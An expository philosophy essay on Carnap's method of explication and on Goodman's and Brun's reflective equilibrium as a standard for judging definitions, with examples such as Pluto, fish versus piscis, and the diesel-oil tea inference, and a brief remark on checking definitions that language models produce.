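# Reflective equilibrium as a standard for definitions, and what it can show about definitions made by AI systems

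## What explication is and what Carnap left unsettled

Explication is a method for replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one that serves some theoretical purpose better. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap (1891–1970) named the method and formulated its best-known rules, although scientists and philosophers had practised it long before. It matters when someone proposes a definition of a disputed term and others have to judge whether the definition is good.

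The word "planet" is a recent case. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* recounts, astronomers kept finding bodies in orbit around the sun that resembled the nine accepted planets, and they had no binding definition for deciding which of them were planets. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union adopted one, under which a planet must orbit the sun, have enough mass for its own gravity to pull it into a nearly round shape, and have cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. Pluto fails the third condition, so it lost its status, and the other eight kept theirs. Some planetary scientists still oppose the definition. A dictionary cannot settle their dispute, because the Union was not trying to report how people use the word, and it is not obvious that better observations would settle it either.

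Language models now also produce proposals of this kind. These programs learn from very large bodies of text to predict what comes next, and developers then train them further to answer questions and carry out tasks. A model asked to define "planet" or "poverty" returns a polished definition within seconds, usually with reasons. The polish is weak evidence of quality, because a model can produce a sentence that reads like a good definition without testing it on difficult cases, and the reasons it gives may not be what produced the wording. Someone therefore has to check the definition against a standard.

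### Carnap's two steps

Carnap gives his fullest account of explication in the opening chapter of *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950; the chapter also appeared in Czech as *O explikaci*, 1968). In an ordinary scientific problem, such as finding the product of 3 and 5 or what happens when an electric current passes through water, both the question and the answer can be exact. Explication is meant to give an exact result, but its starting point is inexact, since otherwise nobody would need the method. Carnap concluded that one can ask only whether a proposed solution is satisfactory, and whether it is more satisfactory than another, because it makes no good sense to ask whether it is right or wrong.

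Carnap called the old, inexact concept the explicandum and the new one the explicatum. The first step is to clarify the explicandum. Carnap held that the wording of the problem matters even when the concept is vague, and that because full exactness is out of reach at this stage, people must do all they can to make the intended meaning at least practically clear. A speaker's term is practically clear to a listener if the listener can correctly predict how the speaker would interpret it in most simple, ordinary cases. To get there, the speaker gives examples of what they mean and what they do not mean, along with an informal explanation. Someone might explain that by "salt" they mean the stuff in the kitchen and not the wide class of compounds that chemists call salts, or that by "true" they mean what applies to statements and reports, and not what applies to a true friend. Carnap complained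 that philosophers very often skip this step and start answering questions like "What is causality?" or "What is justice?" at once.

The philosopher Georg Brun (2015) adds in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* that the first step starts with a word, which may be ambiguous, and ends with a concept, which is the word together with one way of using it. For example, "fish" can mean an animal or a sign of the zodiac, and clarifying it means choosing one.

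The second step introduces the explicatum by stating explicit rules for its use, in the vocabulary of the theory that will use it. For kitchen salt, the explicatum might be "sodium chloride". For truth, Carnap pointed to the logician Alfred Tarski's definition. The rules are usually stated as a definition, but Carnap allowed other forms, such as postulates, and Brun mentions that the philosopher Carl Hempel explicated "explanation" without ever giving a full definition. Carnap denied that the rules must belong to a formal language, though many commentators have assumed they must. The most famous example in the chapter is written in plain words.

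### The four criteria

If no explicatum is simply correct, something else has to separate good ones from bad ones. Carnap named four requirements:

- Similarity: people can use the explicatum in most cases in which they have so far used the explicandum, although "considerable differences are permitted".
- Exactness: the rules for using the explicatum have an exact form, which ties it into a well-connected system of scientific concepts.
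- Fruitfulness: the explicatum helps in formulating many universal statements, meaning empirical laws or, for a logical concept, theorems.
- Simplicity: the explicatum is as simple as the other three requirements allow.

Each is a matter of degree, and an explicatum has to meet them to a sufficient degree.

Carnap's main illustration is the fish. In its prescientific sense, "fish" meant roughly an animal that lives in water, so whales and seals were fish. Zoologists replaced this concept with another under the same name. Carnap calls the new concept *piscis* and defines it as a cold-blooded vertebrate that lives in water and has gills throughout life. Whales and seals are not pisces, so the two concepts do not coincide even approximately. In Carnap's view, the zoologists changed a rule of language. They did not refute an old belief, because people who called whales fish were using the word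 correctly. Factual discoveries prompted the change. Zoologists had found that animals grouped only by living in water share few other properties, whereas pisces share a great many, so biologists can state far more generalizations about pisces.

The choice was still partly a convention. Zoologists could have defined a wider, equally exact concept that kept the whales and seals. It would have been closer to the everyday concept but less fruitful, and they preferred fruitfulness. Österblom (2025), in *Broadening Explication*, doubts that the wider concept could have been as exact, since it is unclear what to do with animals that live in the sea only part of the time. This seems a minor difficulty, because a zoologist could stipulate a threshold, say half of an animal's life. The resulting concept would be quite exact and would still group together creatures with little in common. Österblom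 also points out that Carnap's definition of fish is out of date, because biologists now exclude mammals mainly on grounds of descent. An explicatum can therefore become the explicandum of a later explication.

Carnap's short list of requirements leaves a good deal open, including what similarity demands. The explicatum must be able to replace the explicandum in the contexts that matter, and the purpose of the explication determines which contexts those are. It need not keep all the clear cases and decide only the borderline ones, as many readers have thought. Whales were a clear case of fish, but the scientific concept excludes them. According to Brun, the two concepts need not even share any instances. Mathematicians have replaced the number two with a set, and two well-known proposals pick different sets. The number cannot be identical with both, yet Carnap accepted proposals of this kind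 as legitimate alternatives. His remarks on temperature also fit this reading of similarity. Suppose a person enters the same moderately heated room twice, first from an overheated room and later from the cold outside. The room feels warmer the second time, but the thermometer shows no change. People accept the thermometer's reading and do not treat the mismatch as a reason to reject the concept of temperature.

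Exactness covers several demands. Brun separates the demands that the rules be unambiguous and free of contradiction, which an explicatum either meets or does not, from the reduction of vagueness, which comes in degrees. On vagueness, Brun contradicts Carnap, who wrote that greater precision was the "only essential requirement". Even if piscis, Carnap's own example, were exactly as vague as fish, it would still be the better concept for biology, because its advantage comes from where its boundary runs and not from how sharp the boundary is. Brun therefore asks only that the explicatum be no vaguer than the explicandum, and it is hard to see how else to keep Carnap's example.

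Fruitfulness is hard to measure because it depends on counting universal statements. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Carnap never said how to individuate these statements, and trivial variations can multiply any one of them without end. Carnap also didn't weight the criteria. Simplicity comes last, as a way of choosing between candidates that are otherwise about equal, but no rule fixes how much similarity to give up for how much fruitfulness. Two competent people could apply the same four criteria to "planet" and still disagree about whether Pluto is one.

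### The definition inside an explication

The zoologists defined a new concept, piscis, rather than defining "fish" more exactly. A definition has two parts, the expression it introduces and the expression that explains it. Here the first is "x is a piscis" and the second is "x is a cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate" (leaving out the gills). Both express the new concept, and the everyday concept of a fish appears in neither. An explication includes that everyday concept, the explicandum, as a third part outside the definition. This matters to anyone assessing a proposal, because the claim that piscis is a suitable replacement for fish is not part of the definition.

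Maher (2007) concludes in *Explication Defended* that the definition in an explication cannot be mistaken, because it stipulates what the new term is to mean. The explication can still fail. Its author may have conflated several concepts in the explicandum, or the explicatum may differ from the explicandum in ways that prevent it from serving the old concept's purposes. Someone who objects to the zoologist that whales are fish is therefore asking whether the new concept is similar enough to the old one, not showing that the definition is false. The answer depends on what zoologists want the concept for. A proposer who replies "I am only stipulating" defends the definition but gives no reason to replace the old concept with the new one.

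Some writers hope that a "precising" definition can partly report usage and partly tighten it. Brun tests the idea on the rule that a person is an adult if and only if they have reached the age of 18. If the rule is a stipulation, every 18-year-old is an adult, but if it reports ordinary usage, some 18-year-olds may not be adults. The word "adult" cannot have the same meaning in both roles, so there is again an old concept and a new one.

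Carnap's critics based their main argument on this gap between the old concept and the new one. Peter Strawson objected in 1963 that replacing a concept changes the subject, like handing a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that they wish they understood the human heart. Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, and that nobody blames a bacteriologist for cutting samples with a finer instrument. Maher rightly finds this answer inadequate, because a person puzzled by the everyday notion of probability has a question about that notion, while the bacteriologist never had a question about pocketknives. Maher makes the more modest claim that explication helps with the old question without automatically answering it. Restating a question in exact terms often exposes an ambiguity in the original, and a proof about the exact concept can sometimes be turned back into an argument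 about the everyday one.

### Two limits, and reflective equilibrium

Brun (2017), in *Conceptual re-engineering*, finds two limits in Carnap's account that are more basic than the loose wording of the criteria. The first is that Carnap explains how to replace one concept at a time, but in practice concepts come in groups. The rules for an explicatum use further concepts, which may need explication themselves, and a single new concept such as temperature may replace several old ones, such as warm, cold, warmer and colder. Often the theory to which the explicatum is supposed to belong does not exist yet. Logicians who want to explicate "valid argument", for example, have to build the logic as well as the definition. And several of the qualities that make an explicatum good, such as consistency, wide scope and explanatory power, belong chiefly to theories and only derivatively to single concepts.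 Carnap's own books develop whole systems of concepts but contain no explicit method for doing so.

The second limit is that Carnap describes the steps as a line from clarification to the introduction of the explicatum, although later steps often force people to redo earlier ones. This happened to Carnap himself in 1953, when he and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel looked for an explicatum for "amount of information". One plausible condition was that the information in two statements taken together equals the sum of their separate amounts only if the statements have no factual consequence in common. Another was that the amounts should add up for two basic, independent statements about different objects. But any two such statements A and B have the consequence "A or B" in common, so no single measure can meet both conditions, and they proposed two explicata instead of one.

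Carnap had similar trouble with confirmation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, his preface to the second edition of *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1962) distinguishes two concepts that parts of the first edition had confused. P(H) is the probability of a hypothesis H, and P(H | E) is its probability given evidence E. In the absolute sense, E confirms H if P(H | E) is above some fixed threshold. In the incremental sense, E confirms H if P(H | E) is greater than P(H). If the threshold is 0.8 and E lowers the probability of H from 0.95 to 0.9, then E confirms H in the absolute sense but counts against it in the incremental sense. An ambiguity in the explicandum that the first step was supposed to remove had therefore remained in the finished theory. Brun grants that Carnap knew such things happen, but objects that the official method makes no provision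 for them.

Reflective equilibrium does have a place for them. Nelson Goodman described the method in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. He regarded it as part of a theory of definition and felt no need for a new label; John Rawls named it almost twenty years later in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). An inquirer starts with commitments, the claims about a subject that they already accept, and drafts principles, including definitions, to systematize them. Where the two conflict, the inquirer revises one or the other, and continues until they agree. Knight, in *Reflective Equilibrium*, describes this as mutual adjustment in the light of relevant arguments and theories. Any commitment or principle can be revised. For example, the commitment "Pluto is a planet" conflicts with the principle "a planet has cleared its orbit". The International Astronomical Union gave up the commitment, while a defender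 of Pluto would give up the principle. Agreement alone is not enough, however, since an inquirer could reach it by dropping every awkward commitment. Brun therefore argues that Goodman's description needs two of Carnap's requirements, that the result be similar enough to the concepts the inquirer began with and that it be useful to the theory.

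## How a definition is reached by mutual adjustment

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954), Goodman asked how anyone can justify a rule of inference, a rule about which conclusions follow from which premises. He answered that people justify rules by their fit with the inferences they accept, and justify inferences by their fit with the rules. When a rule and an inference conflict, people revise whichever they are more willing to give up.

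Goodman then remarked that separating valid from invalid inferences is much like "defining any term with an established usage". The definition is shaped by existing usage and then guides how people extend it. Brun takes this remark as the key to the whole method. In a footnote to it, Goodman refers readers to the theory of definition in his earlier book *The Structure of Appearance* (1951), which grew out of a critical study of Carnap's early work. Carnap later described Goodman's definitions as explications, and Hempel noticed the connection as early as 1953. But Goodman did not state in either of these two books that his theory was related to Carnap's 1950 account. Brun supposes that the link was too obvious at the time to need stating. This is a plausible guess, but the argument that the two methods fit together does not depend on it.

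### Points and pairs of lines

*The Structure of Appearance* opens by arguing against the idea that a good definition must pick out the same things as the concept it replaces. A geometer who wants to build geometry out of lines alone can define a point as a pair of intersecting lines. Another definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) traces to the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, uses infinite sets of concentric spheres that shrink towards the point. A pair of lines is not a set of spheres, so at most one of these definitions can pick out the same things as the original concept, and probably neither does, but both serve geometry well.

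Goodman therefore proposed a weaker standard, extensional isomorphism. The extension of a concept is the collection of things it applies to, and the extension of a relation such as "is to the left of" is the collection of all pairs that stand in it. According to Polański (2009), in *Goodman’s Extensional Isomorphism and Syntactical Interpretations*, the new relation is isomorphic to the old if its extension can be produced by replacing each thing in the old relation's extension with a stand-in. The same thing always gets the same stand-in, and different things get different ones.

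On a flat plane, for example, the geometer can let each point's stand-in be the vertical line and the horizontal line that cross there. Endlessly many pairs of lines cross at any point, and each point may have only one stand-in, so the geometer has to choose one pair or use something else, such as the class of all lines through the point. With the chosen pairs, "is to the left of" becomes a relation between pairs of lines, and it must keep the structure of the original relation. No point is to the left of itself, so no pair may bear the new relation to itself. If p is to the left of q and q is to the left of r, then p is to the left of r, and the same must hold for the pairs.

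The relation holds in only one direction. Goodman allowed the stand-ins to be composite, such as pairs of lines, but required the things they replace to be the simplest items in the old extension. Points cannot replace pairs of lines in turn, because the simplest items in a pair are its single lines, and replacing each of those only produces another pair. This is not a problem, since the geometer needs a stand-in for every point but doesn't need a point for every line.

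The standard rules out very little when it is applied to one concept at a time. For "point" alone, it requires only that there be as many stand-ins as points. There are as many real numbers as points on a plane, so "a point is a real number" would pass. The standard rules out much more when the geometer has to define a group of concepts with the same stand-ins. Once pairs of lines stand in for points, "is to the left of" must hold between the correct pairs, "is to the right of" must be its converse, and "coincides with" must hold between every pair and itself. An early choice can leave no good option for a later concept, and the geometer then has to go back and change the earlier choice. Goodman therefore applied the standard to entire systems of definitions. Polański formalizes it and adds the condition that the new vocabulary can define all the relations needed. Polański then proves that,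 when both are met, a uniform translation turns every truth stated in the old terms into a truth stated in the new ones.

### Two tasks inside one replacement

Goodman's standard does not fit Carnap's own example. Whales and seals count as fish in the everyday sense but not as pisces, so there are more fish than pisces, and the first cannot be replaced one-to-one with the second. It also makes no sense to apply the standard to the two sides of the definition of "piscis", because they cover exactly the same animals by stipulation.

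Brun solves the problem by inserting a concept between the explicandum and the explicatum. Zoologists drop whales and seals from the extension of "fish", which gives them an adjusted concept, fish in a biological sense. They then replace that concept with piscis. Extensional isomorphism is the standard for this replacement. Goodman blurred the distinction by using one word, "definiendum", for both the everyday concept and the adjusted one. Only a footnote in a later edition explains that he meant ordinary usage after someone has "trimmed and patched" it.

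Carnap's single requirement of similarity therefore covers two relations. The adjusted concept has to overlap with the everyday concept in what it applies to, so zoologists may move the boundary of "fish" for the sake of theory, but only within limits. The explicatum need not share any instances with the adjusted concept, provided that the two have the same structure. Brun uses this distinction to explain why Carnap seemed to change his mind. In 1950 Carnap mostly had adjusting in mind and wrote as if extensions must overlap. By 1963 he was thinking more about replacing, and accepted that isomorphism may be enough in one situation while another calls for sameness of meaning. The distinction also reconciles two examples that seemed to conflict, since excluding whales from the fish is adjusting, while putting a set in place of the number two is replacing.

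There are two kinds of disagreement about definitions. Two geometers can agree on every geometrical truth about points even if one defines points in terms of lines and the other in terms of spheres. But two zoologists who disagree about whether to count whales as fish will also disagree about whether all fish have gills. The second kind matters much more when judging a definition, because it extends to other claims about the things being defined.

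Brun's diagram places adjusting a concept before replacing it, but nobody can work in that order. To state exactly which animals the adjusted concept covers, zoologists would need an exact concept, which is what the explication was meant to produce. They can instead propose a definition, check which animals it includes and excludes, and decide whether the result is acceptable. If it isn't, they change the definition and check again. They thus arrive at the adjusted concept through the attempt to define. Goodman's 1951 book contains almost nothing on how this adjustment works. Brun finds the missing account in Goodman's later remarks on rules and inferences.

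### Practice and theory

Brun joins the two accounts by moving from concepts to the claims that characterize them. The commitments people start with show what their everyday concept of fish is. They point at the animal in a bowl and call it a fish, they hold that fish live in water, and someone may decline a shark steak because they don't eat fish. The principles of zoology, including the definition of "piscis", determine the new concept. The commitments that remain after all the revisions determine the adjusted concept. Trimming a concept's extension, which Goodman described in 1951, is therefore the same activity as adjusting inferences and rules to each other, which he described in 1954.

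Goodman put the contrast differently. He treated inferences as particular and rules as general, and many later writers describe reflective equilibrium as an interplay between judgments about cases and general principles. Rawls pointed out that people also hold general commitments. Most people would accept, without any logical theory, that "A" always follows from "A and B", and "fish live in water" is general too. Modus ponens (from "if A then B" and "A", infer "B") is a principle when it belongs to a logical theory, but it is also a commitment when a person treats every inference of that form as a good one.

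Brun concludes that commitments belong to a practice and use its established concepts, while principles belong to a theory and use its new ones. This seems right, but it means that someone reading an argument for a definition cannot tell from the wording alone whether "fish live in water" is a commitment or a principle. The reader also has to know which concept of fish the writer is using and what the sentence is used for.

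In Brun's account, agreement is between the commitments as a set and the principles as a system. The philosopher Arthur Prior's invented word "tonk" (1960) shows why testing principles one at a time is not enough. One rule lets people infer "A tonk B" from "A", just as they may infer "A or B" from "A". A second rule lets them infer "B" from "A tonk B", just as they may infer "B" from "A and B". Each rule resembles one that everybody accepts, but together they let people infer "the moon is cheese" from "snow is white", by way of "snow is white tonk the moon is cheese".

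For commitments and principles to agree, Brun requires at least that each set be consistent and that the commitments follow from the principles. He does not require an exact match between the inferences that are valid in a theory and the inferences people accept, because propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", would then fail for covering only some of the inferences people accept. But propositional logic would also fail his minimum requirement if every commitment about validity had to follow from it. The requirement presumably applies only to commitments within the theory's range, which makes it important who fixes that range and when.

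### Sugar and diesel oil

Brun illustrates this adjustment with the word "if". The inference "If Aristotle was in Persia, he was in Asia; he was in Persia; so he was in Asia" is good, and the rule modus ponens permits it. Another candidate rule, denying the antecedent, would permit the step from "if A then B" and "not A" to "not B". But if Aristotle lived before Socrates, he lived in antiquity, and he did not live before Socrates. The rule would let us conclude that he did not live in antiquity, which is false. Because it leads from true premises to a false conclusion, the rule must be rejected.

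A harder case is the inference "If I put sugar in this tea, it will taste fine; therefore, if I put sugar and diesel oil in this tea, it will taste fine." Most people would judge it invalid. But it is an instance of strengthening the antecedent, the rule that from "if A then B" we can infer "if A and C, then B", and this rule is valid in classical logic. Classical logicians read "if A then B" as the material conditional, which is false only when A is true and B is false. Whenever "if A and C, then B" is false, A and C are true and B is false, so "if A then B" is also false. The rule therefore never leads from a true premise to a false conclusion.

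A commitment and a principle now conflict, and the logician can restore agreement by accepting the inference. This is less absurd than it sounds. Suppose someone adds both sugar and diesel oil and the tea tastes foul. Then the premise was false, because sugar went in and the tea did not taste fine. If nobody adds diesel oil, the conclusion is true because its if-clause is false. The logician has to count as true a sentence about diesel oil that nearly everyone would call false, but gets a simple, uniform account of conditionals that includes modus ponens and excludes denying the antecedent.

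The logician can instead keep the judgment and reject the rule. Rejecting that rule alone is not enough, because other principles lead to the same conclusion. If I put in sugar and diesel oil, then trivially I put in sugar. Chaining lets us infer "if A then C" from "if A then B" and "if B then C". Applied to this triviality and the original premise, it gives the unwanted conclusion. The logician therefore has to give up chaining too, and with it the material conditional as an account of "if". Logicians have built theories that do this, but these theories need a more complicated account of when a conditional is true.

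One can also keep both the rule and the judgment by denying that the material conditional adequately represents the English "if" in the sentences about tea. On this view, the rule is valid for material conditionals, and the tea inference, which contains none, is invalid. The theory then covers fewer inferences. Brun notes this possibility but sets aside the question of when a formal rendering is adequate. That is a sizeable omission, because someone could defend almost any principle against almost any counterexample in the same way.

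Each of these revisions produces agreement, so we cannot use agreement to choose between them. Goodman would say the choice depends on what people are unwilling to give up. This assumes that some commitments and principles weigh more than others, but he did not discuss why.

### The two added conditions

Agreement can also be reached too easily. A logician could write down every inference that people accept and call the list a theory. The list would agree perfectly with the commitments but explain nothing. Or the logician could stipulate that an inference is valid if a particular person draws it, and then revise every judgment to match. Brun excludes both cases with the conditions he adds to Goodman's description. Principles have to do justice to the theoretical aims, and a bare list does not, because it systematizes nothing. The resulting commitments also have to respect the initial ones,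 which excludes the rule about a particular person's inferences. Brun remarks that such a rule might belong to an account of authorship or authority, but not to an account of validity.

The theoretical aims also count during the adjustment. A principle's simplicity or wide scope is a reason, though not a conclusive one, to revise a commitment that conflicts with it. A classical logician who accepts the inference about diesel oil is appealing to such a reason. Brun writes only that principles should "do justice to" the aims, because the aims compete. More precision, for example, may mean narrower scope, and no system achieves every aim to the highest degree.

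With the added conditions, the logician can at least compare the ways of dealing with the tea example. Accepting the inference makes the theory simpler but means giving up a firm initial commitment and many others like it. Rejecting the rule keeps the commitments but complicates the theory, and restricting the theory to material conditionals narrows its scope. A mathematician who wants a logic for proofs loses little by ignoring remarks about tea, but a linguist who studies everyday reasoning would lose their subject matter. The choice therefore depends largely on the theory's purpose, and the same evidence about usage can support different definitions for different purposes.

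Brun draws a second meaning of "equilibrium" from this. The word usually refers to the agreement between commitments and principles, but it can also refer to a balance between the two forces that drive the process, which are similarity to the concept people began with and usefulness to the theory they want. Catarina Dutilh Novaes and Leon Geerdink have suggested that reflective equilibrium is inherently more conservative than explication. Brun replies that respecting initial commitments is only Carnap's similarity requirement in a new setting, so it cannot make the method more conservative than Carnap's. That holds for the method as Brun describes it, but an inquirer who weights the initial commitments heavily will still get conservative results.

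### Keeping to the subject

The condition on initial commitments guards against changing the subject. A long series of small, well-motivated revisions may still end with a concept that has little to do with the one people were asking about. Comparing each version only with the one before would not reveal the drift. Brun therefore compares the resulting commitments with the initial ones, which requires a record of the initial ones.

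It is harder to say how close the two sets must be. Brun expects the adjusted concept to overlap with the original, but overlap alone is a very weak test, since a concept that covered goldfish and bicycles would overlap with "fish". He thinks no single precise criterion suits every case and relies on Carnap's formula that the new concept must be usable in place of the old one in the relevant contexts. For a particular explication, he recommends listing clear cases that the new concept should include or exclude, or specifying how it should relate to other concepts. Such a list constrains a proposer more than the general formula does, especially if the proposer writes it before seeing what the definition implies.

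Brun distinguishes this worry from Strawson's objection that explication changes the subject. For Strawson, the everyday concept is itself the subject, so replacing it changes the subject, however similar the replacement. In Brun's sense, the subject changes only if the revisions leave too little of what people were originally committed to. Dropping whales from "fish" therefore changes the subject in Strawson's sense but not in Brun's.

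Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson’s critique of explication as a method in philosophy*, argues that the slogan about changing the subject does not do justice to Strawson in any case. Strawson was interested in puzzles that arise when people reflect on their ordinary concepts. For example, if some dreams are indistinguishable from waking experience, it seems to follow that nobody knows they are not dreaming, and so that nobody sitting in an armchair knows that they are sitting there. On Pinder's reading, to solve the puzzle a philosopher must show which step fails or why the conclusion is acceptable, and must also explain why things seemed otherwise. A new definition of "knowledge" might stay close to the everyday concept, and so meet Brun's condition easily, without supplying that explanation. Similarly, a classical logician who accepts the inference about the tea restores agreement, but has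 not yet explained why nearly everyone who hears the inference rejects it.

Brun's condition addresses only whether a revised concept is still a revision of the concept people started with. Brun does not offer it as a reply to Strawson, and it would not be a complete one. Huang (2023), in *Conceptual Engineering, Folk Commitments, and Reflective Equilibrium*, similarly treats the "discontinuity challenge" as a question about continuity between ordinary people's commitments and philosophers' concepts. One common answer is that a new concept stays on the same subject if it serves the same function as the old one. Carnap's formula about relevant contexts comes close to this. This answer helps only where people can agree on the function, and they may not agree when the term is disputed.

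### What Brun leaves unspecified

Brun acknowledges that much is missing from his account. He calls for a deeper analysis of agreement and a detailed specification of the adjustment process, including why going through it should have any bearing on whether the result is justified. He also wants an account of the relative weight of commitments and principles, and a more informative explanation of what it takes to respect the initial commitments and do justice to the theoretical aims. He sets aside the role of background theories in wide reflective equilibrium.

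Because of these omissions, two logicians could both follow Brun's description conscientiously, reach opposite verdicts on the tea inference, and find nothing in it to show that either had made a mistake. Brun expects and even welcomes more than one justified system, but without weights or a measure of respect for the initial commitments, it is difficult to tell a legitimate alternative from a careless result. Beisbart, Betz and Brun later built a formal model, in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, to answer the suspicion that the method is only a collection of appealing but sketchy ideas.

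## Which judgments the process starts from

In the tea example, the logician thought the inference about diesel oil was bad before looking at any rule. In Brun's account, judgments like this give reasons to revise draft principles and later help to show whether the new concept is still about the same subject. Whoever controls the list of initial commitments can therefore steer the definition, and philosophers disagree about what belongs on the list.

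### What counts as a commitment

Brun (2013), in *Reflective Equilibrium Without Intuitions?*, counts as a commitment any claim that somebody actually accepts, even slightly. People need not have put the claim into words, since they can show that they accept it by treating an inference as valid or rejecting an action as wrong. The claim can come from any source, including perception, memory, a teacher, a plausible guess or an older theory that the inquirer now wants to revise. Rechnitzer and Schmidt (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough*, ask only that the inquirer be willing to accept the claim at least as a working hypothesis. They exclude invented judgments that nobody holds.

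An inquirer also gains new commitments along the way, by observing something or hearing about it. Baumberger and Brun, in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding*, group these with the initial commitments as "input commitments" and contrast them with claims that the inquirer accepts only because the theory under construction implies them. Suppose an astronomer drafts the rule that a planet must have cleared its orbit, applies it to a newly found body and concludes that the body is not a planet. If the astronomer has no other reason for this verdict, it can't support the rule or show that the rule is still about planets in anything like the original sense, because the rule itself produced it. If the astronomer had reached the verdict independently, it would have tested the rule. The sentence "this body is not a planet" is the same either way, so a reader needs to know why the astronomer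 accepted it.

Commitments also differ in weight, which Baumberger and Brun, following Goodman, explain as people's resistance to changing them. This resistance isn't always justified, since a person can cling to a judgment out of vanity or self-interest. Rawls tried to deal with this problem by excluding suspect judgments from the start.

### Rawls's filter

Rawls let only "considered judgments" into the process. In *A Theory of Justice*, as Rechnitzer and Schmidt summarize it, the person judging must want to reach a correct judgment, be clear-headed and calm, and have nothing to gain or lose from the verdict. They must also hold the judgment with some confidence, or at least keep to it over time. His 1950 dissertation and a 1951 paper had also required the person to be a competent moral judge, but any adult with intellectual integrity and some basic education qualified.

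These conditions are meant to rule out the usual excuses for a mistake, such as having been angry, frightened or bribed. Rawls did not claim that judgments meeting them are likely to be true. Rechnitzer and Schmidt therefore call the conditions a weak filter, which removes only commitments with obvious errors. A strong filter would admit a commitment only if the inquirer could already give positive reasons for it.

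Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued in 2010 that the weak filter admits far too many judgments. Their example is the judgment that one is morally required to occasionally kill at random. A person could hold it calmly, sincerely and confidently, and then adjust all their other beliefs to fit it. Kelly and McGrath compare this person with someone who starts out with baseless assumptions about fruit flies. Correctly applying the best scientific methods will expose those assumptions, whereas reflective equilibrium seems to offer no such guarantee. Kelly and McGrath would therefore admit only commitments that already have some rational standing. But then something other than reflective equilibrium has to identify those commitments, and most of the justification would come from that.

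Rechnitzer and Schmidt reply that the mere possibility of such a result does not discredit the method. Some principles of logic and physics, such as Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, also looked absurd at first, and an inquirer cannot know in advance which odd claims will turn out to be defensible. They also think the killing judgment would almost certainly not survive. The inquirer must face every relevant objection, and many objections rest on premises that people hold firmly, such as human rights or some version of the Golden Rule. It is hard to think of even one argument for the judgment whose premises have any credibility. The inquirer also cannot ignore the strength of their other commitments to save this one.

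This is a good reply for random killing, but it depends on how many other firm commitments conflict with the starting judgment. Rechnitzer and Schmidt say they are relying on an empirical assumption about what people believe. Random killing conflicts with much of ordinary morality, while an eccentric verdict about whether some icy body is a planet conflicts with very little. For many definitions, a bad starting judgment is therefore more likely to remain at the end of the process than their example suggests.

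Other critics find the filter too strict. The condition about gain and loss might exclude the judgment "I am being treated unfairly here" because the person making it has an interest in the matter. Rechnitzer and Schmidt think Rawls meant only that people should ask whether they would still agree if they were not affected. But they doubt that people should have to pass even this test before their experience of injustice counts. The demand for calm has a similar problem, since anger can draw attention to a wrong that a calm person overlooks. On the demand for confidence, they quote the philosopher Sem de Maagt, who points out that when most people regarded homosexuality as a sin, someone who judged otherwise may well have been hesitant. Knight gives the example of a person with far-right commitments who also feels some pull towards equality and liberty but has no clear idea of what these require.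 The filter would keep the confident judgments and discard the hesitant ones, even though a good principle might have supported the hesitant ones.

A filter does save time, because the inquirer has fewer judgments to examine and is less likely to get sidetracked. One could also argue for a filter on the grounds that a judgment made purely from self-interest is not a moral judgment. Rechnitzer and Schmidt accept that a filter may be useful when time is short, but they object to making it part of the method, because the filter itself needs a justification. If reflective equilibrium justifies the filter, the inquirer must be able to use the method at least once without a filter.

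They propose starting with every judgment and applying Rawls's conditions later. If a judgment rests on self-interest or a bad mood, that is a reason to give it up when it conflicts with something else. This seems the better policy for definitions, partly because it is harder to abuse. A proposer who may discard "unconsidered" judgments before starting can remove the awkward cases and then present a definition that fits the rest. If the proposer has to keep those cases and give reasons for overruling them, other people can examine the reasons.

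The confidence condition raises a further problem for definitions, because people are often hesitant about exactly the borderline cases that made them want a definition. Dropping those hesitant verdicts does little harm if the new concept can settle the cases either way, as Carnap allowed. But the hesitation shows where the old concept is vague, so an inquirer who records only the confident verdicts will make that concept look more precise than it is.

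### Elgin's initial tenability

The philosopher Catherine Elgin also uses no filter, and gives every initial commitment a little standing of its own. In a passage that Knight quotes, Elgin writes that initially tenable commitments "have a presumption in their favor". An inquirer may give up any of them, but needs a reason, which can sometimes come from considerations that had no standing at the start. The finished account should also explain why the abandoned commitment seemed reasonable at the time.

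Elgin thinks some commitments must have credibility that does not come from their fit with the rest, because coherence can increase credibility but cannot create it. For example, the claims in a well-plotted novel support one another, but that is no reason to believe them.

According to Brun, formal work on this problem suggests that very little is needed at the start. The fact that someone is committed to a claim p need not make p probable, so long as it makes p more probable than before:

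P(p | someone is committed to p) > P(p)

For example, suppose p has a probability of 0.3, and that people accept p with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false. If one person accepts p, its probability rises to about 0.39. If five people accept it independently, it rises to about 0.76. But if people were just as likely to accept p when it was false, a thousand of them could agree and its probability would still be 0.3. Independence matters too, because if four of the five are only repeating what the first one said, the probability stays at 0.39. (For a verdict such as "Pluto is a planet", p has to be about the concept people already have, since on Carnap's view a new concept can be suitable or unsuitable but not true or false.)

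The obvious objection is that accepting a claim may not make it more likely to be true. Baumberger and Brun explain Elgin's idea by saying that an initially tenable commitment has something in its favour, or is at least where we find ourselves starting. These are very different, because everyone starts with some prejudices, and a prejudice need not have anything in its favour.

Baumberger and Brun answer this by replacing Elgin's one requirement with two. Inquirers must respect their input commitments, which keeps them on the subject, and enough of their final commitments must have credibility that doesn't depend on their fit with the rest. That credibility can come from observation, testimony or a background theory, for example. An astronomer might call a body a planet because it looks round in a blurred image, then get a sharper image that shows it is shaped like a potato. The original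 judgment has now lost the support it had from observation. The astronomer still has to explain why they gave it up, but can't use it to support the new definition. Similarly, a prejudice can be among the input commitments without adding any credibility to the result. How much independent credibility the final position needs is still debated.

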